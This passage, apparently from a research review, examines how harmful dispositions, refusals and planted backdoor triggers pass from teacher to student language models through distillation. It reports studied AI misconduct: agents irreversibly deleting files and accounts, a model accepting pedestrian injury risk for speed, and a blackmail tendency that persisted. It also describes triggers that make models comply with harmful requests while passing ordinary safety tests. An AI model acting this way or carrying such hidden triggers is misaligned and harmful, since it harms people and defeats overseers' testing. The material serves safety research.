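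The teachers answered 16,364 questions with step-by-step reasoning. Tang and Yen kept a question only if all four versions of the teacher, including the unmodified model and the control, answered it correctly at least once. They then took the first correct answer from each of the three versions that would teach students. Without this filtering, one teacher's students might have trained on easier questions or on more mistakes, and either could have changed their behaviour. The training sets covered the same 6,943 questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. They differed only in how each teacher had worked out and worded a correct answer.

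The students were Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. Qwen2.5 comes from the same company as the teacher but is a different base model, and the other two come from separate families. Tang and Yen repeated the whole procedure with teachers made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. The table gives harm avoidance in percent.

| Model tested | Before training | Harm-accepting teacher | Unmodified teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
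|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B teachers themselves* | – | 24.9 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24.1 | 28.1 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Ministral-8B student | 14.0 | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
| *Mistral-Small teachers themselves* | – | 21.2 | 36.8 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B student | 35.3 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 |
| Granite-4.1-8B student | 24.1 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 |
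| Ministral-8B student | 14.0 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |

With the Qwen3 teachers, every student took on some of its teacher's attitude. The two modified teachers differed by 31 points. Over three training runs with different random seeds, the average gap between their students was a large share of that, at about 23 points for Qwen2.5 students and 20 for Granite students. The largest gaps were 27.7 and 23.5 points.

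The harm-accepting teacher did not always make its students worse. Granite and Ministral ended slightly above their starting points, but well below where they ended when trained on the unmodified teacher's answers. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more cautious about objects, so part of the effect is general caution. Control pragmatism was 85% for its Qwen2.5 student, compared with 95% for the harm-accepting teacher's Qwen2.5 student.

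In one scenario, an AI running a delivery fleet could halve delivery times at a 5% risk of minor injuries to pedestrians. The two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks. The student of the harm-accepting teacher chose the faster routes, partly because other companies had already done so. The student of the harm-avoiding teacher kept the safe routes and cited a duty to minimise harm to people.

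The results with Mistral teachers are much weaker. Granite's three scores are nearly identical, and the Qwen2.5 student trained on the unmodified teacher avoided harm less often than the one trained on the harm-accepting teacher. The Mistral teachers differed by 27 points, almost as much as the Qwen3 teachers, so too small a difference between teachers cannot explain the weaker results. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. No other group seems to have repeated the study yet, so it is hard to say which teacher family is more typical.

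Choosing between two written options also differs from acting. Tang and Yen tested the students on PropensityBench, which gives an agent a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that would work. When the harmful tool had an openly harmful name, the harm-accepting teacher's students used it somewhat more often than the harm-avoiding teacher's. In scenarios where the student called any tool, the rates were 31% and 26% for Qwen2.5, and 75% and 68% for Granite. The Granite difference mostly disappears if unfinished scenarios count as failures.

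*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) found larger effects in agents. It gave a teacher a habit of deleting files and accounts, had it carry out safe tasks, and discarded every record that mentioned deletion. A student trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The student's rate ranged from 9% to 60% across training seeds. It also increased on average when the teacher was a Llama model and the student a Qwen model. Part of the effect came from training on plans of this format rather than from the teacher's habit, but that part vanished when agents could investigate before acting. In that setting, 33.9% of the student's episodes still ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

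### Why refusals did not follow

On HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the students' compliance with harmful requests did not consistently match the teacher's attitude to harm. This is only weak evidence that harmless answers cannot pass on a teacher's tendency to refuse, because the teachers themselves refused at nearly the same rate. The harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher complied with 5.5% of HarmBench requests and 30.7% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 5.0% and 31.4% for the harm-avoiding one.

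When teachers do differ in their refusals, their harmless answers can pass the difference on to students, at least when teacher and student are copies of the same model. König and colleagues weakened their teachers' refusals by shifting activations along the refusal direction. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe replies to 92% of harmful requests, and the student trained on its harmless answers did so for 60%. With Llama-2, the student's unsafe rate stayed low for longer as the teacher's rose. It was only 5% when the teacher's was 45%, but reached 33% when the teacher's was 97%.

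Refusing harmful requests and avoiding harm while pursuing a goal are therefore at least partly separate dispositions. A developer who tested only a student's refusals could easily miss the change that Tang and Yen found.

### Two percent of the tokens

To find out which parts of the answers carried the attitude, Tang and Yen gave both modified teachers the same prefix at every position and recorded each teacher's most probable next token. A divergence token is one that is most probable for the teacher writing the answer but not for the other teacher. Earlier research had found that such tokens account for most of the transfer through number sequences.

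About 2% of positions contained a divergence token. Most of these tokens were ordinary words, punctuation or formatting, and no word about harm or safety was among the forty most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher. "How" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's.

For each teacher, Tang and Yen list the five words whose divergence rates differed most. These are "spread", "how", "rather", "round" and "highlights" for the harm-accepting teacher, and "hold", "re", "outcome", "held" and "alone" for the harm-avoiding teacher. Eight of these ten words, or close forms of them, also occur in the endings used to train the corresponding teacher. For example, the harm-accepting endings include rounding a risk down, and the harm-avoiding ones include deciding on the harm alone. Some of these words are common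 enough to appear by chance, but the overlap suggests that part of what the answers carried was left over from the teachers' training.

They then trained new students with the divergence tokens left out of the loss. As a control, they left out the same number of randomly chosen other positions instead. The gap in harm avoidance changed as follows.

| Student | All positions | Without random positions | Without divergence tokens | Reduction relative to random |
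|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 points | 27.1 | 19.6 | 28% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 points | 26.1 | 9.5 | 64% |

The Granite result is convincing, because 9.5 points is well below the gap in any of its three ordinary training runs. The Qwen2.5 result is less convincing, because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of 18.7 points with nothing left out. A reduction to 19.6 is therefore within the variation between seeds.

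Both gaps remained statistically significant, so some of the signal must also lie elsewhere. The two teachers can agree on the most probable token but give it quite different probabilities, and over millions of sampled tokens these differences affect the text. The excluded tokens also stayed in the prefix, where they could influence what the student learned about later tokens.

These results suggest that a student can learn things from a text that a reader can't find in it. Every answer was correct and about science, yet the students made different choices about injuring people. The answers contained a trace of the teacher's attitude because each word was sampled from probabilities that the teacher's training had changed. It is harder to explain why students generalise from that trace to decisions about harm.

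*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a possible answer. In its experiments, a teacher that preferred tigers paraphrased ordinary instruction data, and the student's acquired preference depended on a single direction in its activations. Training may move the student along such a direction because this is an easy way to make the teacher's wording more probable, and the direction then also affects unrelated answers. The teacher and student were both Llama-3.1-8B, so the explanation may not extend to Tang and Yen's pairs, but one of their results is compatible with it. When they gradually moved the weights of the harm-avoiding teacher's student toward those of the harm-accepting teacher's student, harmful choices also rose gradually, while a random change of the same size had no comparable effect.

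### Rewording the answers and training for safety afterwards

Even if the attitude lies in word choice, having another model reword the answers might not remove it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had already found that paraphrases can pass on a simpler trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase unrelated sentences. A copy of the model trained on these paraphrases named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18 points.

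Tang and Yen used nearly the same instruction to have each untrained student model paraphrase the Qwen3 teachers' answers. In all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the student of the harm-avoiding teacher still avoided harm more often. The gap was 26.5 points with Granite as the rewriter and Qwen2.5 as the student, but only 3.7 with Ministral as both.

The paraphrases were fairly light. When Qwen2.5 rewrote the answers, more than 90% of the words at divergence positions still appeared somewhere in the new answer, and about 65% were divergence tokens again. A heavier rewrite might remove more.

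Paraphrasing the teacher's answers also affected the students' harm avoidance. Qwen2.5 students trained on Ministral's paraphrases avoided harm 10 to 27 percentage points less often than before training, whichever teacher had written the originals. Ministral itself rarely avoids harm, so the students may have inherited this tendency from it. But Granite's paraphrases of the unmodified teacher's answers raised the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance to 54%, far above Granite's own 24%, so inheritance from the paraphrasing model cannot fully explain these effects.

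Diluting the answers worked better. When half came from the unmodified teacher, the Qwen2.5 student's harm avoidance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a student trained only on the unmodified teacher's answers. For the Granite student, the same result required three-quarters of the answers to come from the unmodified teacher.

Tang and Yen also tried to correct students after distillation, using supervised training on safe answers and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model to raise the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. One set of DPO pairs covered safety in general, and another conflicts between harm and goals. The table again gives harm avoidance in percent.

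| Student | Qwen3 teacher | No further training | Supervised safety training | General DPO | DPO on harm and goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6 | 3.1 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0 | 3.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7 | 7.6 | 72.5 | 62.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1 | 4.1 | 65.5 | 55.0 |

Supervised safety training raised the students' compliance with HarmBench requests to 60% or more and lowered their scores on held-out knowledge questions by 13 to 27 points. Such broad damage suggests that something was wrong with the data or settings, so this result is poor evidence about supervised safety training in general.

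Both forms of DPO raised harm avoidance, but a difference remained between the teachers' students. For Granite, general DPO cut that difference from 16.6 points to 7.0, and the harm-accepting teacher's student ended well above where the unmodified teacher's student had started. A developer can therefore use good preference training to more than offset an inherited attitude, but some of the teacher's influence remains. For Qwen2.5, the difference hardly shrank.

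### Teacher probabilities without teacher text

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers, so it uses none of the teacher's wording. Tang and Yen had Qwen2.5 and Granite answer the same 6,943 questions, while a Qwen3 teacher supplied only the probabilities it assigned to their text. Qwen2.5 shares nearly all of the teacher's vocabulary, but Granite has a different tokenizer, so for Granite they compared the probabilities of short stretches of text that began and ended at token boundaries in both models.

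On average over three seeds, the Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 35.8% of scenarios after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 28.4% after learning from the harm-accepting one, a gap of 7.4 points. For the Granite student, the rates were 42.5% and 33.4%, a gap of 9.1 points. So a student can pick up a teacher's attitude to harm from its probabilities without seeing any text the teacher wrote.

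These gaps are less than half as large as those after training on text, but the training settings also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that text carries attitudes better. Both groups of students went through the same questions about twice, but the text-trained students had about 870 weight updates and the on-policy students had 217. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked ten times higher in the text runs. Tang and Yen did not tune the on-policy settings.

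The loss and the source of the text differed too, and either can determine what a student picks up. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) found that whether students learned new facts depended almost entirely on the direction of the KL divergence, and hardly at all on which model wrote the text. The source of the text can matter for incidental style, though. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to answer only in Spanish. A student trained with reverse KL on the teacher's text began using Spanish, but one trained with the same loss on its own text did not.

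Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a fairer comparison. Their teachers had learned to give bad advice or misleading explanations, summaries and critiques about medicine, finance or sport. The students started as copies of the teachers from before that training. All three methods used the same 240 everyday prompts and number of updates, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. For the two methods that used teacher-written answers, a judge model first removed any answers that looked misaligned. The table gives the percentage of answers in later tests that were coherent but harmful or misleading.

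| Model | Teacher | Text only | Full probabilities on the same text | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

The students in the two middle columns trained on identical answers, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the logits, which added 10 to 13 points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which text and logits agree on average only when samples are unlimited and unfiltered. Here the students had at most 1,200 answers, and the filter had removed the most revealing ones.

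Filtering the students' own answers during on-policy training made almost no difference. Llama's rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without. The teacher's probabilities carried the trait even on text that no misaligned model had written. When Askin and colleagues trained Llama on the standard written solutions to maths problems, matching the teacher's full distribution raised its rate from 6.7% to 21.8%.

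Replacing everyday prompts with maths problems lowered Llama's rate in a narrower test from 67.2% to 24.5% with on-policy distillation and from 57.6% to 25.6% with training on text, which eliminated the advantage of on-policy training. Tang and Yen's questions were also technical, which may be another reason their on-policy gaps were modest.

Tang and Yen cite a second 2026 paper, *Covert Influence Between Language Models* by Shah, Chooi and colleagues, as further evidence that traits can pass through on-policy distillation.

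### Teachers that nobody modified

Claude and GPT, which followers copy, have not been deliberately trained to accept harm. A difference created by deliberate training may transfer more readily than one that arises naturally. *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that differences produced by task-specific training passed to students consistently, while those due only to model size passed weakly or not at all. That work concerns on-policy training, but Tang and Yen's teachers also differed because of a short, narrow course of training, and their answers contained leftover vocabulary that an ordinary teacher's would not.

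Their results include two unmodified teachers, although they do not compare them in this way. Qwen3-32B avoided harm 14 points more often than Mistral-Small, and its students avoided harm more often than Mistral-Small's in all three cases, by 14 to 19 points. We would expect this pattern if students inherited an unmodified teacher's attitude to harm. But the two models' answers differ in many other ways, and the sets of questions left after the correctness check may have differed too. Mistral-Small's answers also lowered Qwen2.5's rate of harm avoidance from 35% to 27%, further from Mistral-Small's own rate of 37%.

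Other studies of ordinary teachers usually lack a second teacher for comparison. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from reasoning teachers agreed with stereotypes in 10.5% of cases on ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for comparable instruction-tuned models. Toxicity differed less, at 20.3% compared with 17.7%. The students may have inherited the higher rates from their teachers, or the fine-tuning may have weakened what they had learned before.

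The best evidence so far is Google DeepMind's finding that a tendency to blackmail persisted when a student was trained on Gemini's answers and faded when it was trained on other models' answers. No one had built that tendency into the teacher for the experiment, but the student was a Gemini base model, so Gemini's text may have affected it unusually strongly.

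## A refusal that appears only on a hidden trigger

The disposition toward harm of Tang and Yen's teacher models left faint traces throughout their science answers. Some dispositions appear in far fewer answers. For example, a model might refuse requests about nerve agents but otherwise act like any other assistant. A follower who collects only everyday answers from it would never see a refusal.

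Researchers study an artificial version of this problem using backdoors. They train a model to do something unusual, such as refuse, whenever its prompt contains a particular word or phrase (the trigger), and to behave normally otherwise. Most of this research concerns attackers who plant a backdoor in a model and then publish the model. Backdoors are convenient for studying distillation because the researcher knows exactly what triggers the behaviour and can control how often the trigger appears in the student's training data.

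### The same prompts with two training signals

The most direct comparison of text and logits comes from *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, by Jonibek Mansurov and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B teachers to give a fixed refusal sentence whenever a trigger appeared in an otherwise harmless request. Each teacher was trained on about 1,000 examples, half of which contained the trigger. They tried four triggers: a made-up word, two five-digit numbers, and a set of three ordinary words scattered through the prompt.

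The students then trained on 3,000 questions from Dolly, with no triggers added. One group learned to predict the text of the teacher's answers, and the other learned to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. Both groups used the same prompts, learning rate and number of passes through the data. For each teacher, one student started from the same original model as the teacher, and the other was a smaller model from the same family.

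GPT-4o mini labelled each reply as a refusal or not. The table shows the percentage of prompts containing the three-word trigger that each student refused.

| Student | Before distillation | Trained on text | Trained on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |

The teachers refused 99–100% of these prompts. Without the trigger, the logit-trained students refused only 4–6%, so they had learned a conditional refusal rather than a general habit.

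Across all four triggers and both sets of students, one trained on Dolly and the other on number sequences, the refusal rate averaged 20.5% with logits and 1.7% with text, compared with 2.2% before distillation. For the Dolly students alone, it averaged 31.0% with logits and 1.3% with text. Most of these figures come from single training runs, so the exact values might not repeat. But on Dolly, logits produced more refusals than text in all 16 combinations of student and trigger.

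### Refusals in the students' own words

A common test for a backdoor is to search the model's replies for the exact planted sentence. Here the match rate was 0.0% for every student, including the Gemma student that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts.

The students had paraphrased. Some gave a generic apology, some claimed not to understand the question, and some treated a harmless task as sensitive. Others gave the trigger as the reason for refusing. One student declined to write a database query, saying that the made-up word was not valid in the query language. Mansurov and colleagues examined 60 paraphrased refusals from the 1.7B Qwen students trained on logits, across the three rare triggers, and found that 14 named the trigger. A developer could easily mistake such a reply for sensible input checking.

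These replies also make it unclear whether the students had learned the trigger itself. The researchers compared each triggered prompt with the same prompt without the trigger, but they did not try inserting other odd words or numbers. A student that had learned to object to any out-of-place text would get the same score as one that had learned the trigger. The three-word trigger has a similar problem, because scattering its words through a sentence makes the sentence ungrammatical. The untrained students answered the same garbled prompts, so distillation did change the students' behavior, but they may have learned a broader rule than the teacher's.

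Training on text may have had a small effect that the refusal rate doesn't show. After triggered prompts, the average probability per token (geometric mean) of the planted sentence was about 4% for untrained Gemma-4B, 25% for the student trained on Dolly text and 56% for the one trained on logits. Part of the rise could come from learning the teacher's general style. We can't rule this out because Mansurov and colleagues did not publish the same measurement for the students on prompts without a trigger.

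### Benchmark knowledge passed through both methods

The researchers also trained separate teachers on multiple-choice science questions and distilled them in the same ways. The students' training text contained no benchmark questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the Dolly students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with either text or logits. On ARC-Challenge, which has school-level questions, it rose from 72.7% to 75.9% with text and 75.2% with logits.

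The GPQA result is fairly weak evidence. The test has 198 four-option questions, the students started near chance, and the gain amounts to nine or ten more correct answers. The teacher had also trained on the test questions. The ARC-Challenge result is better evidence because its teacher saw only training questions. The smallest Qwen student went from 50.0% to 57.3% after training on this teacher's text, but scored 49.2% after training on text from an unmodified teacher. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format, because the teacher had learned to answer with a single letter using the same template as the test.

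More surprisingly, the same student reached 56.3% on ARC-Challenge after training only on the teacher's continuations of lists of random numbers, compared with 47.4% after training on an unmodified teacher's continuations. Earlier experiments showed that a teacher's fondness for an animal can pass through number sequences, an effect known as subliminal learning. But in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that this transfer occurs with LoRA and disappears when training updates all of the student's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports the same limit. Mansurov and colleagues updated all the weights, and one of their largest gains was in a student of a different size from its teacher, where subliminal learning usually fails. Their result may therefore have another cause, and it needs repeating with several seeds.

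Refusals hardly passed through number sequences. The average was 2.1% for students trained on the numbers as text and 9.9% for those trained on the logits.

### How a hidden condition can affect ordinary answers

As the gradient calculation showed, training on text and training on logits move the student in the same direction on average. If planting the refusal had left the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts unchanged, neither method could have passed it on. The logit-trained students learned to refuse, so planting the backdoor must also have shifted the teacher's probabilities on prompts without the full trigger.

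Mansurov and colleagues suggest that such shifts are visible in the logits but rarely change the sampled text. Suppose a teacher normally begins a refusal with probability 0.0001, but with probability 0.002 when a question contains one of the three trigger words. If 300 of the 3,000 questions contain such a word, there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 sampled answers is a refusal. In that case the text contains no evidence of the rule, but the logits still show the twentyfold difference on all 300 questions, in every pass through the data.

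Benchmark training presumably changes the teacher more broadly, so many sampled tokens would each carry a little of the change. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* offers some support. Traits that did not correspond to a single direction in the teacher's activations did not pass to its students, and a constant shift in one direction does not match a refusal that depends on a trigger well.

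If the signal comes from prompts that partly match the trigger, triggers made from common words should transfer best, and they did. With logits on Dolly, students refused an average of 57.5% of prompts for the three-word trigger, whose words the researchers had chosen because they were frequent in the training prompts, and 22.2% for the three rare triggers. The same three-word trigger produced a refusal rate of only 5.0% when students trained on the logits for number sequences, which contain almost no words. On number sequences, the numeric triggers transferred better than the verbal ones (13.5% compared with 6.3%), though one student's score of 35% accounts for much of that gap.

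De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) introduced the idea of building a trigger from common words, in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, had already searched automatically for triggers that still work when the student trains only on clean data. De Muri and colleagues began with six published backdoors that make a Llama 2 model comply with harmful requests. They distilled each teacher into a clean copy of Llama 2 by matching logits on Alpaca. None of the students complied with more than 6% of triggered requests, even though one teacher complied with 93%. Words from these triggers appeared in at most about 1% of the Alpaca prompts.

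They then planted a trigger made of several words that are each common but rarely appear together. The teacher, an 8B Llama model, complied with 99.0% of harmful requests that contained all the words. Its 3B student complied with 23.9%, compared with 1.9% without the trigger. When the planted behaviour was answering in French, the student's rate was 62.8%.

To find where the signal came from, De Muri and colleagues removed every training prompt that contained a trigger word, then put these prompts back in stages. The more of them the student saw, the more strongly the backdoor transferred. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one trigger word, probably because these were far more common than prompts with several. This comes close to demonstrating the mechanism directly, at least for logits. Mansurov and colleagues describe these experiments as distillation from text, but De Muri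 and colleagues matched logits throughout, so the results do not show whether the backdoor would also have transferred through text.

Mansurov's Gemma-4B student refused 41.5–46.0% of prompts containing the rare triggers, which is harder to explain because a made-up word and two arbitrary five-digit numbers are unlikely to have appeared in Dolly. Rare triggers hardly transferred in De Muri's experiments. Refusal may transfer more easily than compliance with harmful requests. Or the Gemma student may have learned to refuse prompts with strange text in general. Control strings would have shown whether it had, but they are missing.

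### Putting the trigger in the training prompts

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the student's training prompts do include the trigger, in *Inherited or Learned?*. They used teachers and smaller students from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. The trigger was a rare two-letter string, and the planted behaviour was again a fixed refusal. Of the 3,000 Dolly prompts used to train each student, 150 (5%) contained the trigger. The string came at the end of the instruction in one version of the experiment and at a random position between words in the other.

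The main students learned from text and logits, weighted equally. For comparison, the researchers trained other students without a teacher, using human-written answers to the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered prompts. In two of the settings, they also trained students on the teacher's text alone.

They tested each model on 120 new instructions in eight versions: one with the trigger, six with other two-letter strings in the same place, and one unchanged. This allowed them to measure selectivity, defined as

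S = A − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C₆) / 6

where A is the refusal rate with the trigger and each C is the rate with one of the other strings. A model that refuses only on the trigger has a selectivity of 1. A model that refuses equally often on any odd string has a selectivity of 0, however often it refuses on the trigger.

The table gives refusal rates in percent, averaged over three teachers per row.

| Family and trigger position | Teacher, trigger | Teacher, other strings | Student, trigger | Student, other strings | No-teacher student, trigger |
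|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, end | 99.5 | 99.0 | 95.0 | 43.7 | 10.4 |
| Llama, end | 100.0 | 70.6 | 96.9 | 5.8 | 92.1 |
| Gemma, end | 99.7 | 13.1 | 97.4 | 16.9 | 87.7 |
| Qwen, random | 96.3 | 51.4 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 7.8 |
| Llama, random | 99.5 | 38.3 | 47.4 | 28.4 | 15.3 |
| Gemma, random | 99.9 | 14.1 | 79.2 | 25.5 | 30.6 |

The refusal rate on the trigger alone is misleading for several of these models. The Qwen teachers trained with the string at the end of an instruction refused after almost any two letters there, not just the trigger, so their selectivity was 0.005. Their students refused slightly less often on the trigger but less than half as often on the other strings, which raised selectivity to 0.51. With random placement, selectivity fell in all nine teacher-student pairs, but for different reasons. The Qwen students barely learned the refusal, while the Gemma students learned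 it but also refused more often than their teachers on the wrong strings.

### What the teacher added

With the trigger at the end, the Llama and Gemma students learned the rule from the 150 examples almost as well without a teacher (selectivity 0.89 and 0.77) as with one (0.91 and 0.81). The three Llama teachers' selectivities ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, yet all their students ended up near 0.91. These students apparently learned the boundary from the data instead of copying their teachers'.

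Qwen's results were different. Without a teacher, its student refused on about 10% of triggered prompts, no more often than on the other strings. With the teacher's text the rate was 62%, and with text and logits it was 95%.

Both sets of training data gave the same fixed refusal as the answer to the triggered prompts, so the jump from 10% to 62% doesn't show that a backdoor passed through the teacher's text. The sets differed only in the answers to the other 2,850 prompts, which contained no trigger. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student from the same family could fit the teacher's answers more easily than human writing, which left it more capacity to learn the 150 unusual examples. The average loss is consistent with this: it was 0.6–1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9–2.1 on the human answers. If they are right, the teacher's text helped the student learn a rule that was already in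 the data.

Adding logits further raised the refusal rate on the trigger from 62% to 95%, but it also made the students refuse more often on wrong strings. The text-only students had a selectivity of 0.40, so they must have refused on about 22% of prompts with wrong strings, and adding logits roughly doubled that to 44%. The Qwen teachers refused on nearly every wrong string, so the students probably learned some of this lack of discrimination from the logits, along with the refusal itself. Selectivity still rose by 0.11 overall, although for one of the three teachers the difference was too small to distinguish from noise.

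The rule is harder to learn from examples when the trigger's position is random, because each of the 150 examples puts the trigger in a different context instead of always at the end of the instruction. With random placement, the teacher raised selectivity from 0.10 to 0.54 for Gemma and from 0.03 to 0.19 for Llama. The teacher's text alone raised Llama to 0.11, about half of that gain. The smallest student, Qwen at 0.5B, never became selective with random placement, even when 10% of prompts contained the trigger. Its size may be the reason, but the three model families also differ in earlier training and teacher size.

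### Position in the prompt

Sumit and colleagues then moved the trigger within the prompt to test where each model would respond to it. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger only at the end still refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused on 85–88% of prompts with the trigger at the end, but only 10–14% with it in the middle. Gemma students trained without a teacher showed the same pattern.

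So the students had the teacher's text and logits but did not learn how the teacher would respond to the trigger in a position they had not seen. An auditor who tested one of these students with the trigger in the middle would conclude that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor.

Nief and colleagues found a similar dependence on context in subliminal learning. They trained a Qwen student on number sequences from a teacher with a preference for wolves, always using Qwen's default system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In the best case, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals with that prompt and in 13% with an empty one. A student can apparently tie a behaviour to whatever was constant in its training data, even if the teacher's behaviour doesn't depend on it.

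### How exposure reconciles the two studies

Text passed on almost nothing in Mansurov's experiments, but Sumit's Qwen students, trained on text alone, refused 62% of triggered prompts. The results differ because Sumit's students saw the trigger 150 times. When a teacher refuses nearly every triggered prompt, a single sampled answer to such a prompt shows the refusal as clearly as the logits do. Logits have the largest advantage over text when the prompts don't contain the trigger and the student has to learn from small shifts in the teacher's probabilities.

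The number of triggered prompts in training also matters. With 60, Sumit's Qwen students refused on only 7% of prompts with the trigger at the end, even when trained on logits. With 150 they refused on 95%, and with 300 on 98%.

When no training prompt contained the trigger, the studies got different results for students trained on logits, but this may be because they counted refusals differently. Sumit and colleagues found selectivity within 0.004 of zero in every family, whereas Mansurov's students often refused on rare triggers. Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if the reply began with the exact planted sentence, and Mansurov's students also scored zero by a similar measure. Sumit's students may also have paraphrased the refusal, which a judge model might have detected.

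A third experiment supports this account of exposure. In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Llama teacher to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. They then included the trigger in 2% of the prompts used to train a student of the same size. The student complied with 56.7% of triggered requests after training on text and 61.7% after training on logits. Results varied by 8–10 points between runs, so the two methods did not clearly differ.

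On-policy distillation reached 89.2%. The backdoor still transferred when the researchers discarded any harmful answers the student happened to write, so the teacher's reinforcement of those answers does not explain the result. In another test, Fu and colleagues blended the teacher's probabilities for a prompt with and without the trigger, then used the blend in both cases. With that difference removed, the gap between the student's triggered and ordinary behaviour almost disappeared.

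More passes through the training data can make up for a small number of triggered prompts. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that reliably refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They trained a 3B Qwen student on-policy with 1,000 ordinary prompts and only 10 triggered ones. After 8 passes through the data, the student almost never complied with triggered requests, but after 16 it complied with about 67%. A 1.5B student taught by the same 3B model complied with almost no triggered requests throughout training when it had 10 triggered prompts, but complied with about 81% when 3% of prompts had the trigger.

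Luo and colleagues attribute the slow start partly to the student usually assigning low probability to the teacher's most likely tokens, which fits the weakness of reverse KL described earlier. Without the trigger, their students complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests and were safer than before distillation. An ordinary safety test, which wouldn't include the trigger, would have shown only this improvement.

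### From planted triggers to real safeguards

A developer might want a model to refuse only in a narrow dangerous domain, such as the production of nerve agents. Ordinary prompts almost never fall in that domain, just as they almost never contain a planted trigger. If the two cases are alike, a copy trained on the model's text responses to ordinary prompts will not learn the refusal, while a copy trained on its logits may learn some of it, provided the prompts come close enough to the subject. With enough prompts from the dangerous domain, either method could probably transfer most of the refusal.

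A real safeguard may transfer more easily than an arbitrary string because the student already has some idea of what a nerve agent is. If the student is a tuned assistant, it probably already refuses many requests about them. A cautious teacher is also presumably a little more likely than usual to refuse prompts on related topics, such as pesticides, industrial accidents and the history of chemical weapons. Its logits on those prompts might act as the common trigger words did in De Muri's experiments.

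The nearest direct evidence is less encouraging. One of the six backdoors that De Muri and colleagues tested had a topic, the company OpenAI, as its trigger instead of a fixed string. When the topic came up, the teacher complied with 19.3% of harmful requests. The student complied with only 5.0%, compared with 2.0% when the topic did not come up. But the backdoor was weak even in the teacher, and probably few of the training prompts mentioned OpenAI.

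A condition defined by meaning may also be harder to copy precisely. In an extension of their experiment, Sumit and colleagues used an ordinary sentence about the regulatory climate as the trigger for Qwen. The students refused 96% of prompts that ended with this sentence. But they also refused more often than their teachers after harmless sentences that asked for a clear, concise or step-by-step answer. The selectivity scores imply refusal rates of about 27% for the students and 7% for the teachers. If a safeguard became less selective in the same way, the student would refuse some ordinary chemistry questions.

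Selectivity is therefore also a useful measure for safeguards. Suppose one student refuses 90% of questions about nerve agents and 60% of questions about pesticides, while another refuses 80% and 5%. The first student looks safer on a test with only dangerous questions. But its selectivity is 0.30, compared with 0.75 for the second, and most of its apparent caution is a general tendency to refuse questions about toxic chemicals.

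The results on position suggest another gap that a simple test could miss. A teacher may refuse a dangerous request wherever it appears, including inside a long document or a web page that an agent is reading. If the student's training data contains such requests only as direct questions, the student may learn to refuse only those. Gemma's behaviour with a two-letter string is weak evidence for this, but varying the format of the dangerous prompts is an easy precaution.

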